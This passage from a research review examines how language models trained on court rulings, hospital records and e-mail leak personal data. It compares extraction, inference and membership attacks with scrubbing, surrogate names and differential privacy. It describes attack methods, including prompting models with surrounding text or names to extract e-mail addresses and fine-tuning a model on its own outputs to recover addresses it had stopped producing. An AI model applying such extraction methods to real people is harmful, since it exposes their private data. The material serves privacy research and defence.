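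In other experiments, formulaic legal wording seemed to make leakage harder to detect. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fragments to Facts*, fine-tuned models to summarise doctor–patient conversations or criminal court documents. Their attacker knew a few facts from a person's record and tried to tell whether it also contained another specific fact. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, three versions of the attack had AUCs (50% for guessing) of 66 to 73% on medical records but only 55 to 61% on legal ones.

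Rosenblatt and colleagues had expected this because legal language overlaps more with everyday language. Many defendants' records may also share a phrase such as "criminal possession of a weapon", so the phrase reveals little about any one of them. By contrast, almost half of the medical terms occurred only once. One version of the attack worked much better on those terms than on repeated ones, though another showed the reverse. Both training sets had fewer than 1,000 records, and the target was a condition or an offence, not a name, so the result does not contradict the GPT-2 figures. It does show that sharing a sentence pattern with many other people can sometimes protect a person.

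### An experiment that would isolate structure

None of these studies varied the structure of a text while keeping the people and facts the same. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (Borkar, 2023) moved identifiers out of their usual setting, in a smaller, earlier version of the experiments with Enron addresses in Wikipedia text. GPT-2 Small leaked 44 of 6,523 addresses in about half a million tokens. Addresses can therefore leak without the structure of an e-mail, but the study did not run a matching test with the same addresses left in e-mails.

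A better test would use several thousand invented people with full names of similar length and rarity. Each person would have the same number of facts and mentions, in texts of the same length. Only the wording would change, in the two ways that people tend to mix up in the argument about structure.

| | One person's mentions repeat the same wording | One person's mentions vary in wording |
|---|---|---|
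| Everyone's texts share the same sentence patterns | Stock court phrases, repeated in each ruling on a case | Stock phrases, but a different one for each mention |
| Each person's texts have their own patterns | A personal biography, copied from document to document | Free prose, like a set of reviews |

Researchers would train the same model on each version for the same number of passes. They would repeat the training several times and assign the names to different versions each time, so an unusually memorable name could not distort the result. All three leakage tests would then use the same people. In the inference test, the wrong candidates would have to fit the context as well as the right one does, so the model could not rule them out by nationality.

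To separate memorization from guessing, the researchers could use a method from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who split a collection into halves and train one model on each. The model trained without a person's record shows how well that person's details can be guessed from general patterns. If the other model does better, the difference comes from training on the record.

If the argument about structure is right, the version with stock phrases repeated in each ruling should leak most. If a model learns only where names belong from shared patterns, those patterns should increase extraction but have little effect on inference, which would depend on whether each person's own wording repeats. If all four versions leak about equally, the differences between judgments, e-mail and reviews must have other causes, such as the form of the names or the number of copies. Researchers could also test whether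 a text's subject matters once its form is fixed, by rewriting the facts of each person's illness as a judgment and the facts of their lawsuit as a discharge summary.

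## Recalled, guessed or boilerplate: what counts as a leak

Suppose a model fine-tuned on St Aldwin's mail writes the address o.pennimarsh@staldwins.example. The model may have memorised the address from Odo Pennimarsh's signature, or it may have combined his name, which a user had just typed, with the format that all the hospital's addresses share. The output is the same in both cases, and many leakage tests would count both as successes.

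### Four questions about an apparent leak

Four questions help to tell such cases apart.

| Question | How to check | If not a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Is the string real? | Look for the person, account or event | No: the model invented it |
| Was it in the training data? | Search the training text from every stage of training | No: it is a coincidence, or the model copied it from the prompt |
| Would the model have produced it without that data? | Run the same test on a matching model trained without it | Yes: it is a guess or a stock phrase |
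| Does it attach to the right person? | Compare the output with the source document | No: it is a real detail about someone else, or about nobody in particular |

The remedy depends on whether the model memorised Odo's address or guessed it. If the model memorised it, the hospital can delete the address from the mail and retrain, but if the model guessed it, deletion will not help as long as other staff addresses show the format. A correct guess can still do harm, because a fraudster can use the address to write to Odo. But the fraudster could have made the same guess without the model, so training on Odo's mail added little to the risk.

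Comparing with a second model is the check that takes the most resources. Some of the studies below replace it with a less demanding check or leave it out.

### E-mail addresses that contain their owner's name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron e-mails. They excluded Enron's own addresses, which consist of a first name, a dot, a last name and the company's domain. A model that has learned this pattern can produce any employee's address from the name, so a correct answer would not be evidence of memorisation. This left 3,238 pairs of names and addresses at other domains. The table shows how many of these addresses the largest model produced.

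| What the attacker supplied | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address in the training text | 5.47% |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 8.80% |
| The owner's name, in three short prompts | 0.03% or less |
| The owner's name, in an imitation of a quoted e-mail's header | 1.24% |
| The name, plus five other people's addresses at the same domain | 37.06% |

The last row is the weakest evidence of a leak, although it looks the most alarming. Huang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that found the most common pattern in the five example addresses and applied it to the name, and it got 46.85% right without a language model.

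The 1.24% is better evidence, although it amounts to only 40 addresses. The researchers repeated the test with the same number of Enron contacts whose addresses were not in the training data, and the model got 0.19% right, or about six. If the two sets were equally easy to guess, roughly 34 of the 40 correct answers depended on the model having seen the address in training.

With 200 tokens of context, the model produced 285 correct e-mail addresses, of which 42 fitted none of the 28 common patterns that Huang and colleagues had listed. It may have memorised many of the others too, but this is hard to establish because it could have guessed them from the patterns. The researchers conclude that the models memorise addresses but are poor at linking them to their owners, so the risk to any particular person is low.

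Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models on e-mail addresses and telephone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers. The researchers scored overlap from 0 to 1, based on the longest stretch of characters that the prompt and answer shared. The average score was 0.90 for the e-mail addresses the model got right and 0.50 for the rest. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the correct answers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. For answers that scored below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

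Luo and colleagues infer that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorisation. This is convincing for telephone numbers but less so for e-mail addresses. Odo's surname is part of his address, so a strict limit on overlap would exclude it even if the model had memorised it from thirty copies of his signature. A high overlap score therefore does not rule out memorisation, although a low one makes a guess unlikely. They studied only pretraining, so their results provide little evidence about a model fine-tuned on one company's mail.

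In the February 2026 tests by Subramani and colleagues, the largest model was given up to 80 preceding tokens and reproduced 13.6% of the 483 e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses verbatim. For IP addresses alone, the rate was 14.2%. The researchers had checked the items by hand and knew they were in the training data. They did not compare the model with one trained on other text, so we don't know how many of the items the first model could have guessed.

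Partial matches also earned credit, but they are harder to interpret. An e-mail address with the right domain and the wrong username earns part of the score, though it may not belong to anyone. Area codes were about five times as likely to appear correctly as whole telephone numbers. An area code suggests where someone lives, but many people share it.

### Names made from the answers

*Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026) derived each person's name from their Enron address, turning something like o.pennimarsh into "O Pennimarsh", so every question contained much of its answer. Huang and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem.

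The researchers trained GPT-2 Medium on 3,000 of these pairs, then on unrelated text until it produced fewer of the addresses. They then fine-tuned it on 50 of its own answers, without telling it which were correct. This raised the share of 100 target addresses that it produced from 42% to 63%. To measure guessing, they applied the same final update to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. That model produced 13% of them both before and after the update. This is a fair estimate of what a model can guess from the pattern alone, so most of the 63% depended on earlier exposure.

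The researchers also changed the kind of address. The last three rows come from separately trained models, and the non-Enron test used an earlier version of the method with three rounds of fine-tuning.

| Names and addresses | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Names made from the addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Invented names paired with random strings | 1% | 1% |
| Addresses outside Enron's domain | 46.0% | 46.7% |
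| Names taken from a separate header field | 29% | 84% |

The random strings show that exposure alone was not enough. In a related test, a model produced 95% of such strings right after learning them, but only 1% after training on unrelated text. Fine-tuning it on its own answers brought back almost none. The result for addresses outside Enron's domain also suggests this, although fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs raised the figure for those addresses to about 81%.

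The 84% needs a different explanation. About half of the 50 answers used for that update were already correct target addresses, so the update partly trained the model on addresses it could already produce. Still, the names in this test did not come from the addresses, so the effect is not just a result of how the researchers made the names.

In these experiments, the models seem to combine recall and guessing. A model can guess most of an address from the format, and having seen the address before makes it more likely to produce the right version than the alternatives. For a single address, there may be no clear answer to whether the model remembered or guessed it. Comparing the model with one that hasn't seen the data can still show how much the training raised the risk.

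### Hospital notes and their stock phrases

In clinical text, the main difficulty is distinguishing a patient's story from phrases that appear in thousands of notes. In the Yale-led study *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) first looked for exact copying. They tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further trained on medical text, including the MIMIC-III hospital notes. They gave it 50 tokens from a note and checked whether its continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. It did in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2 itself.

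The Llama 2 model in this comparison had only 7 billion parameters, but size can hardly explain a 150-fold difference. Training on the notes clearly caused most of the copying. It is less clear whether the copying exposed anyone, because the curators of MIMIC-III had already removed the listed identifiers, and 30 matching tokens could describe an unusual accident or a routine examination.

Li and colleagues read a sample of copied passages from another model, Meditron, which had learned from clinical guidelines and journal articles. Of 400 passages from the guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer. The researchers divide memorisation into three kinds:

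- Beneficial memorisation is accurate recall of medical knowledge, such as a treatment guideline.
- Uninformative memorisation is the repetition of disclaimers, headings and other standard text.
- Harmful memorisation includes patients' details and word-for-word clinical notes, but also answer options from medical exam questions used in training.

This division is useful because it stops developers from treating every copied sentence as a privacy failure. But it sorts passages mainly by content, which does not determine whether they harm a particular person. An exam answer is not personal data. "History of alcohol use disorder" is a stock phrase in hospital notes, and it exposes a patient only if a reader can link it to them.

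### What the Yale records revealed

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifiers left in. The outputs of one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, contained 3,192 pieces of PHI: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Software detected these items, and the researchers confirmed that each one appeared in the corresponding patient's record in the training data.

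The paper gives no matching count for the model before fine-tuning, so the 3,192 items are not necessarily 3,192 memorised details. The model could have repeated an age from the prompt, for example. The test for copied passages does include the original model, and it shows why the comparison matters:

| Length of prompt | Copied 30 tokens, before fine-tuning | Copied 30 tokens, after fine-tuning |
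|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

With long prompts, the original model's rate was about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's, although it had presumably not been trained on these hospital records. It may have copied from the prompt or used standard phrases. The definition of PHI was also broader than HIPAA's list because it included the names of doctors and hospitals, so the 901 names may not all be patients' names.

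The researchers then read a random sample of 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 98 pieces of potentially sensitive content beyond the usual identifiers.

| Content | Cases |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the medical history, such as a daughter | 32 |
| Laboratory and other medical findings | 29 |
| Use of alcohol, drugs or tobacco, and similar histories | 19 |
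| Names and locations of hospitals, and a doctor's name | 9 |
| Medication | 7 |
| Family trauma | 2 |

These categories differ in how much they could hurt someone. A person could lose a job over a history of drug use if the reader knew whose it was, while "the daughter provided the history" fits many patients. The count can't be scaled up to all 10,000 outputs because of how the researchers chose them. The same reading revealed 30 identifiers that the software had missed, but 23 were only the patient's sex, which HIPAA allows a hospital to leave in.

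### Why an earlier study could not link names to illnesses

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether someone who knows a patient's name could learn the patient's illnesses from a model. They put invented names into the MIMIC-III notes where the curators had removed the real ones, and trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, on these notes. For each of 27,906 patients, they had the model rank possible conditions by how well each fitted a sentence containing the patient's name.

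For diagnosis codes, the two main versions of the model had AUCs of 61% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. But a list that ranked conditions by how common they were, and was the same for every patient, scored 93%, so an attacker would have done better using the list than the model. Adding the patient's name to every sentence in the training notes barely changed the model's results.

In another test, Lehman and colleagues trained a second program to read BERT's internal numbers for a name and a condition and predict whether the two belonged together. It reached an AUC of 92%, but it scored 93% when the researchers left out the name. The 92% is therefore misleading as evidence of a leak, because the program had mostly learned which conditions were common.

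Even a real patient's name in the output may be a coincidence. An ordinary BERT model had not been trained on the notes, yet 7.7% of the different surnames it generated matched those of patients in the collection. The share for the main clinical model was 3.1%.

In text the clinical model generated freely, 23.5% of the relevant sentences paired a patient's name with a condition the patient really had, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. Lehman and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised these pairs or was just generating conditions that many patients had.

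Their findings seem to contradict those from Yale, but the experiments asked different things.

| | Lehman and colleagues | Li and colleagues, hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, which fills gaps | Llama 3, which continues a text |
| Training text | Notes with invented names, where 0.3% of sentences had the patient's surname | Real records with the identifiers left in |
| What the researchers supplied | The patient's name | Text from the patient's record |
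| What counted as a leak | Picking out the patient's conditions | Repeating identifiers or passages from the record |
| Comparison | The most common conditions | The original model, for copied passages only |

A model could therefore continue Ilse Tarrowby's discharge summary word for word and still fail to give her diagnosis when someone types only her name. Lehman and colleagues tested the situation of a stranger who has only a patient's name, while the Yale experiment is closer to that of a hospital clerk who pastes part of a patient's record into the model.

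The older study is only mildly reassuring about strangers. The researchers tried fairly simple attacks on one type of model, and they still advised others to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes. In Furukawa and Oprea's later experiments, a name alone was enough to recover more e-mail addresses from a larger model after fine-tuning.

### What the attacker must already know

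In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied EHRMamba2, a model that reads and writes medical codes instead of sentences. Each code stands for an event such as a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory result. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records.

The model received different amounts of a patient's record and predicted the rest many times. The prompt left out codes that directly revealed a sensitive diagnosis, and the test checked whether the predictions included that diagnosis. The diagnosis counted as flagged if it appeared in more than 30% of the runs. The percentages in the table are AUCs.

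| What the attacker supplied | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness | Flagged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 55% | 62% | 60% | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 67% | 71% | 67% | 63 |
| First 50 codes | 74% | 75% | 72% | 387 |

Someone who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing. Knowing 50 codes could reveal more, but anyone with that many would already have much of the patient's medical record. Few strangers would, though an insurer might. Even with 50 codes, the flagged predictions were right only 41 to 72% of the time, depending on the type of diagnosis.

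A correct prediction also does not have to come from memory. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, which could also lead a doctor to suspect HIV. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of runs for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record. Tonekaboni and colleagues considered that case more suspicious because the prompt contained no clear sign of alcohol abuse.

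To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern, they changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If a small change in age makes the model stop predicting the diagnosis, it has probably tied the diagnosis to one person. In the two examples they discuss most closely, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. But the model might also have recognised a patient by an unusual sequence of codes, and changing the age would not reveal that. Retraining the model without the patient's record would be a stronger test.

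The researchers also tried prompts containing diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts produced worrying scores, but their diagnosis codes stood for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, so an attacker who typed either code would already know the sensitive fact.

Sound medical reasoning can harm a patient. If an insurer uses the model to work out from a blood count that a customer probably has HIV, the customer suffers whether or not their record was in the training data. Deleting the record would not prevent this harm, so the remedy has to be a limit on how the insurer may use the model.

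### When the judgment is already public

Text that a model copies exactly from a judgment may be just a quoted statute or a standard opening sentence. A harder case is a model that reproduces facts about a named party. Suppose the court had published Ilse's judgment with her name in it, and a model generated the statement that her hospital dismissed her after she fell ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome. The statement is true, comes from the training data, would be nearly impossible to guess and concerns the right person.

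This is a leak in the technical sense because the model has revealed personal data from its training text. The information need not have been secret, since none of the four questions concerns secrecy. How much the leak harms Ilse depends on what it adds to the sources people can already consult.

A model arguably adds nothing when an attacker needs the surrounding passage to extract an address from public training data. Huang and colleagues point out that the attacker must first find that passage, and can then simply read the address. The same applies to someone who prompts a model with a page of Ilse's judgment, but not to an employer who types only her name and asks what she is like to work with. The employer might never have thought of looking in a court database. However, an ordinary web search for her name might also bring up the judgment, so what the model adds should be judged against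 that search. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use public information in ways that the people who shared it did not expect.

Whether an output counts as a leak also depends on the purpose of the request. A lawyer who asks for the facts of a Strasbourg case by its name already has the applicant's name, and a legal research tool would be less useful if it withheld it. If the same tool inserted Ilse's name and illness into a letter about another client, it would expose her for no reason. A test that only counts names would not distinguish these two outputs.

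Information can also stop being public. If the Strasbourg court grants an applicant anonymity after publication and masks the name in its copy, a model trained on the earlier version can still connect the name with the case. Other copies may survive on the web, so the model may not be the only source, but the developer can no longer defend the output by pointing to the court's website. Developers can catch this problem by checking outputs against the current version of the judgment rather than the training data, which still contains the name.

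A judgment being public does not excuse a model's false claims about a person. If another Ilse Tarrowby applies for a job and the model attributes the lawsuit to her, the answer is false even if every detail in it is real. The same happens if the model calls a witness the defendant, or reports a conviction but omits the acquittal on appeal. A leakage test that looks for matching strings would record the exposure of the person in the judgment but miss the harm to the job applicant, who may not appear in the training data.

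## Why scrubbing and differential privacy work unevenly across the three domains

A hospital that trains a model on staff e-mail can try to keep a person's address out of the output by scrubbing the e-mail first, training with differential privacy, or both. Scrubbing removes only the identifiers that the software recognises. Differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising identifiers, because it limits how much any one record can change the model. However, it protects individual records, and one person's details are often spread over many of them.

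### How a scrubber finds identifiers

Most scrubbers combine several detectors. Pattern rules find strings with a fixed shape, such as telephone numbers and dates. Word lists match common names and places. A tagger, which is a model trained on labelled text, uses the surrounding words to classify "Rose" as a patient's name or a flower. A general-purpose language model can do the same from written instructions. A hospital can also take each patient's name and record number from its database and search the notes for them.

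*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* reports the toolkit developer's tests of several detectors on nursing notes with 844 labelled identifiers. The table shows the share of these identifiers that each detector found (recall) and the share of its detections that were correct (precision).

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 25.7% | 87.1% |
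| Tagger trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

Masking everything that either detector flags raises recall, because each finds some identifiers the other misses, but it also keeps the false alarms from both. In a related test, the developer had the language model check its own detections, and this check removed about a quarter of the real identifiers.

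A recall of 99% still leaves many identifiers in a large collection. If the text contains one million, the number left is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,000

The more identifiers a document contains, the more likely scrubbing software is to miss at least one. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) uses collections that average about 78 identifiers per German discharge letter, 81 per Strasbourg judgment and 12 per Enron e-mail. If the software missed 1% of identifiers and the misses were independent, a document with n identifiers would have a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of keeping at least one. At these averages, the chance is 54% for a letter, 56% for a judgment and 11% for an e-mail. Because software tends to repeat its mistakes, the misses are concentrated in fewer documents but expose the people in them more thoroughly.

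### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar text

A detector's recall on one collection does not reliably predict its recall on another. The model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%, was trained on i2b2, an older collection of hospital notes. A tagger relies on the contexts in its training data, so an unfamiliar abbreviation before a name can mislead it, while a word list matches the name in any context. Dictionary tools may find less than 97% of names in other collections, because the developers of deid, a well-known dictionary tool, built it using these nursing notes and included lists made for them in its standard version.

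When a tagger is used on notes from a new source, its recall drops most for names of institutions. Posada and colleagues trained a tagger on notes from Stanford and tested it on other Stanford notes and on i2b2. It found 90% of doctors' names at Stanford and 85% in i2b2, but for hospital names the share fell from 79% to 39%. A person's name looks much the same in any hospital, but each hospital has its own buildings, wards and abbreviations.

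Precision can also fall sharply. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of ClinicalBERT on American discharge summaries and on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to a rheumatologist, some of them scanned or handwritten. Recall was similar, at 95% and 93%, but precision fell from 89% on the summaries to 20% on the letters, where the model masked nearly a fifth of the harmless words. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents software for de-identifying clinical notes, cites a review in which physicians found that most false alarms changed a note's clinical meaning.

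### Identifiers that the human labels also miss

Researchers measure a scrubbing tool's recall against labels made by people, who also miss identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, August 2026) tested eight language models and several older tools on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had labelled 5,322 identifiers. The best model, given instructions based on HIPAA's list of identifiers, found 96% of them. Stanford's TiDE system found 76%, although the researchers had switched off its search for each patient's known details.

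The best model missed 211 identifiers, and 61 of these were local details such as the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", or the name of a building. When the researchers added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61 without being retrained. The longer instructions also caused more false alarms, but adding a list of things to leave alone partly corrected this.

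The models also masked 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not labelled. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all 49 to be PHI. The researchers then relabelled the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which raised the number of labelled identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. A tool that found 99% of the original labels and none of the added ones would have a true recall of 86% on those notes.

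The ten notes are an extreme sample, and most of the added identifiers were names of places or institutions, which usually reveal less than a patient's name. But the unlabelled identifiers may not be harmless, because a specialist clinic, a rare cancer and a date of treatment could together identify one child.

### The case for automatic masking in German courts

Masking personal data by hand is an even larger task for courts. Evert and her team in Erlangen argue that Germany could publish as many as 1.5 million rulings a year only if masking were fully automatic. Labelling the Strasbourg judgments took an average of 22 minutes each. At that rate, masking 1.5 million rulings by hand would take 550,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 340 people.

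The team considers recall above 99% essential for direct identifiers because it assumes that missing even one always reveals the person. But if each ruling contained ten direct identifiers, 99% recall would still leave 150,000 of them in the published text each year. The team therefore also counts the share of rulings with at least one missed direct identifier.

| Local court rulings | Recall, direct identifiers | Recall, everything to be masked |
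|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 98.90% | 96.05% |
| Traffic law | 99.11% | 97.38% |

These results come from models trained on the same narrow types of case, and up to six people labelled or checked each text. The team later extended the method to other areas of law, but found that models need separate training or adaptation for each area and type of court.

In heise online's interview *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert doubts that a clerk can reliably check the software's work. She says people overlook names in long documents and pay less attention as the software improves. In her example, the software missed the name of a witness called Wiese, the German word for "meadow", throughout a ruling. A clerk might catch this, but she thinks they are unlikely to find the few errors left in text that already looks masked.

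Her conclusion depends on showing, for each type of case, that the software makes fewer mistakes than clerks do. Law students found missed names in published German rulings, which makes it plausible that the software does better. But because this has to be shown for each type of case, a court can't rely on good results from tenancy law when it starts publishing medical negligence cases.

### Hiding missed names among invented ones

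Realistic invented names, or surrogates, can hide the real names that a scrubber misses, which would stand out in a text full of "XXXX". Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, concluded that this could raise effective recall above 99% without a better detector. Effective recall counts a missed identifier as hidden if the reader doesn't recognise it as real:

effective recall = 1 − (share missed × share of the missed that readers recognise)

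They also called for more rigorous tests, and the team later tested surrogates against a more determined attacker. A health care provider shared 800 notes containing surrogates. The attacker labelled everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, then used those labels to train a tagger that imitated the provider's. If the imitation tagger missed something that looked like an identifier, the provider's tagger had probably missed it too.

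The attacker correctly flagged 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%), but also flagged 191 invented ones. At the same rates, the attacker would flag about 6,800 of the 10,000 identifiers left in the earlier calculation, along with about 6,200 invented ones. Surrogates therefore help against this attacker, but much less than against an ordinary reader.

The quality of the replacement names matters too. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's system matched them to a person's gender but not their ethnicity. A missed Vietnamese name might then stand out as real in a note about a patient who needs a Vietnamese interpreter.

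Using the same surrogate for every mention of a name creates another weakness. If the software replaces Ilse Tarrowby with "Greta Holm" in nine places but misses her name in the tenth, a reader who realises that both names refer to the same patient can undo all nine replacements. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* warns of this risk. Choosing a new surrogate for every mention avoids it but makes it impossible to follow one patient from note to note.

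### Thirteen detectors on letters, judgments and e-mail

Maier and colleagues, another group in Erlangen, tested surrogates and scrubbers on legal, clinical and e-mail text. They masked any text that at least one of 13 detectors flagged. The table shows how many of the words in people's names they found and how much other text they left unmasked.

| | Discharge letters | Strasbourg judgments | Enron e-mail |
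|---|---|---|---|
| Words in people's names found | 99.98% | 99.58% | 99.06% |
| Harmless words left unmasked | 86.9% | 85.0% | 62.4% |

In an October blog post with the same title as the preprint, *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) concluded that a large enough set of detectors makes pseudonymising clinical text "very safe". The evidence is strong for patients' and doctors' names, since only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained across 400 letters. But the curators had already removed the original names, and the researchers had inserted artificial ones, which may be easier to find. The system also left at least one identifier of a kind it was meant to replace in 9.5% of the letters.

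The system also left all dates in place by design. Dates made up about 85% of the identifying words in the letters, and anyone who knew when a patient went into hospital could still use them to identify the patient. The researchers recommend shifting dates before release. Posada and colleagues did this with the Stanford notes. They moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which preserves the intervals between events.

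Maier and colleagues also tried to recognise people by the words around their names. After masking, a trained attacker ranked the right person first in 3.9% of attempts on the e-mails. An untrained attacker did so in 0.9% of attempts, down from 72% before masking, while guessing would succeed in 0.03%. Little can be concluded from the same test on the letters, because the untrained attack had succeeded only 2.7% of the time even before masking. More than half of the people appeared in a single letter, so an attacker had nothing to compare it with. None of these tests measured whether a patient could be found through details such as a night job and a twin sister, which would remain even if every name were removed.

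In judgments, a language model identified people more often when their names had been replaced with neutral labels than with invented names (surrogates). Given one masked mention and ten candidate names, it chose correctly in 34% of cases with labels and 11% with surrogates, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized the original judgments, which are public, and that the invented names interfered with recall. An attacker who knows the method can replace the surrogates with labels, so a court shouldn't rely on this protection. On the discharge letters, which are not freely available, the model did no better than guessing with either type of replacement.

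Maier recommends improving recall rather than devising cleverer replacements. When the system masked only what at least two detectors flagged, recall for names in the e-mails fell to 83%, and the number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816. The full system had higher recall, but it also masked 38% of the harmless words in the e-mails, so a model trained on such text would have little chance to learn how people ask colleagues for help.

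### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two training collections, D and D′, that differ in one unit, such as one e-mail. M is the training method, which includes some randomness, and O is any set of possible results. The method satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the unit can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.5, adding one e-mail can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 8, the limit is a factor of about 3,000. To enforce these limits, the training program caps how far each record can adjust the model and adds random noise to the adjustments. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of records share, but mostly not a name that appears in only one.

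The guarantee protects whatever unit the developer chooses. For the e-mails about Ilse, the choices include the following.

| Unit | What the guarantee hides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Whether a particular message was in the training data | Copies and other messages about her |
| One mailbox | Everything Odo contributed | What Karin's mailbox contains about her |
| One person mentioned | Everything about Ilse | Any message that nobody recognised as being about her |

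Lukas and colleagues distinguish between hiding who contributed the data and hiding whom the data is about. The two often coincide because sensitive facts tend to stay with a few people, but they differ when several colleagues discuss one person's illness. In principle, differential privacy could solve this by using the person mentioned as the unit of protection. But someone would first have to find every message about that person, including those that call her "Odo's night nurse", which is harder than the task at which scrubbers already fail.

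### One person in twenty e-mails

Suppose a hospital trains with ε = 0.5 for each e-mail, and Ilse appears in 20. Removing the e-mails one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.5 at each step. For all 20, the limit is

(e^0.5)^20 = e^10 ≈ 22,000

The guarantee for Ilse is therefore only ε = 10. If a model trained without these e-mails would reveal her diagnosis in one output in a million, the guarantee would allow a model trained with them to reveal it in about 2% of outputs. If the allowance δ is one in a million for one e-mail, it can also grow to about 3.4% for 20.

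These are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower. But to give Ilse the protection that ε = 0.5 suggests, the hospital would need ε = 0.025 for each e-mail, which requires much more noise. It would also have to know in advance how many e-mails mention any one person. Lukas and colleagues note that such group sizes are often unknown, and that assuming the worst case makes the model much less useful.

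### Leakage at epsilon 8

Lukas and colleagues repeated their attacks on models trained with record-level differential privacy (ε = 8). The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, with the reduction from the unprotected model in brackets.

| Test | Court cases | E-mail | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 2.98% (8 times lower) | 2.31% (3 times) | 6.51% (2 times) |
| Reconstruction of people's names | 0.55% (33 times) | 0.55% (23 times) | 0.35% (5 times) |
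| Inference, 100 candidates | 8.32% (8 times) | 3.78% (13 times) | 4.29% (7 times) |

Differential privacy reduced leakage in every test, but it changed which text leaked most. Court cases had the highest extraction rate from the unprotected model, and reviews had the highest from the protected one. Name length probably explains part of this, because protected models hardly ever produced long names, such as the full names in judgments. A short, common name can also turn up by coincidence. Only 3 to 12% of the names that the protected models produced were in the training text.

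Inference still succeeded much more often than the 1% expected from guessing, especially for court cases, where the success rate was 8.32%. Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning patterns that many records share, such as the link between surnames and towns, so some of these successes may not depend on the applicant's own record.

The formal guarantee can't explain how well the models protected personal data. A name in the e-mails occurred almost 12 times on average, so if each occurrence was in a different message, the limit for that person would be above ε = 90, which is practically no guarantee. The noise still seems to have suppressed most rare details. Names that occurred only once never leaked from the protected models, although some leaked from the unprotected ones. A developer who relies on this effect has to measure it for each model, because the formal guarantee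 doesn't ensure it.

### What the two defences cost together

For court cases, Lukas and colleagues also compared differential privacy with scrubbing, and added a membership inference test, where 50% means guessing.

| Training method | Perplexity | Extraction recall | Inference, 100 candidates | Membership inference, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 14 | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Scrubbing | 16 | 0% | 1% | 82% |
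| Both | 16 | 0% | 1% | 50% |

Scrubbing protected names better than differential privacy did, but an attacker could still often tell which sentences the model had seen. Differential privacy prevented that, and adding it to scrubbing did not raise perplexity further in this test. Each method, and the two combined, made the model noticeably worse at predicting text than the unprotected model, which had a perplexity of 9. Some of that loss comes from hiding names at all, since masking names in the unprotected model's output also raised its perplexity to 14.

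The 0% leakage figure is too favourable because the researchers used the same tagger to scrub the training text and to look for leaked names. A name that the tagger missed in the training text could also go undetected in the output.

### Adding noise to Dutch hospital notes

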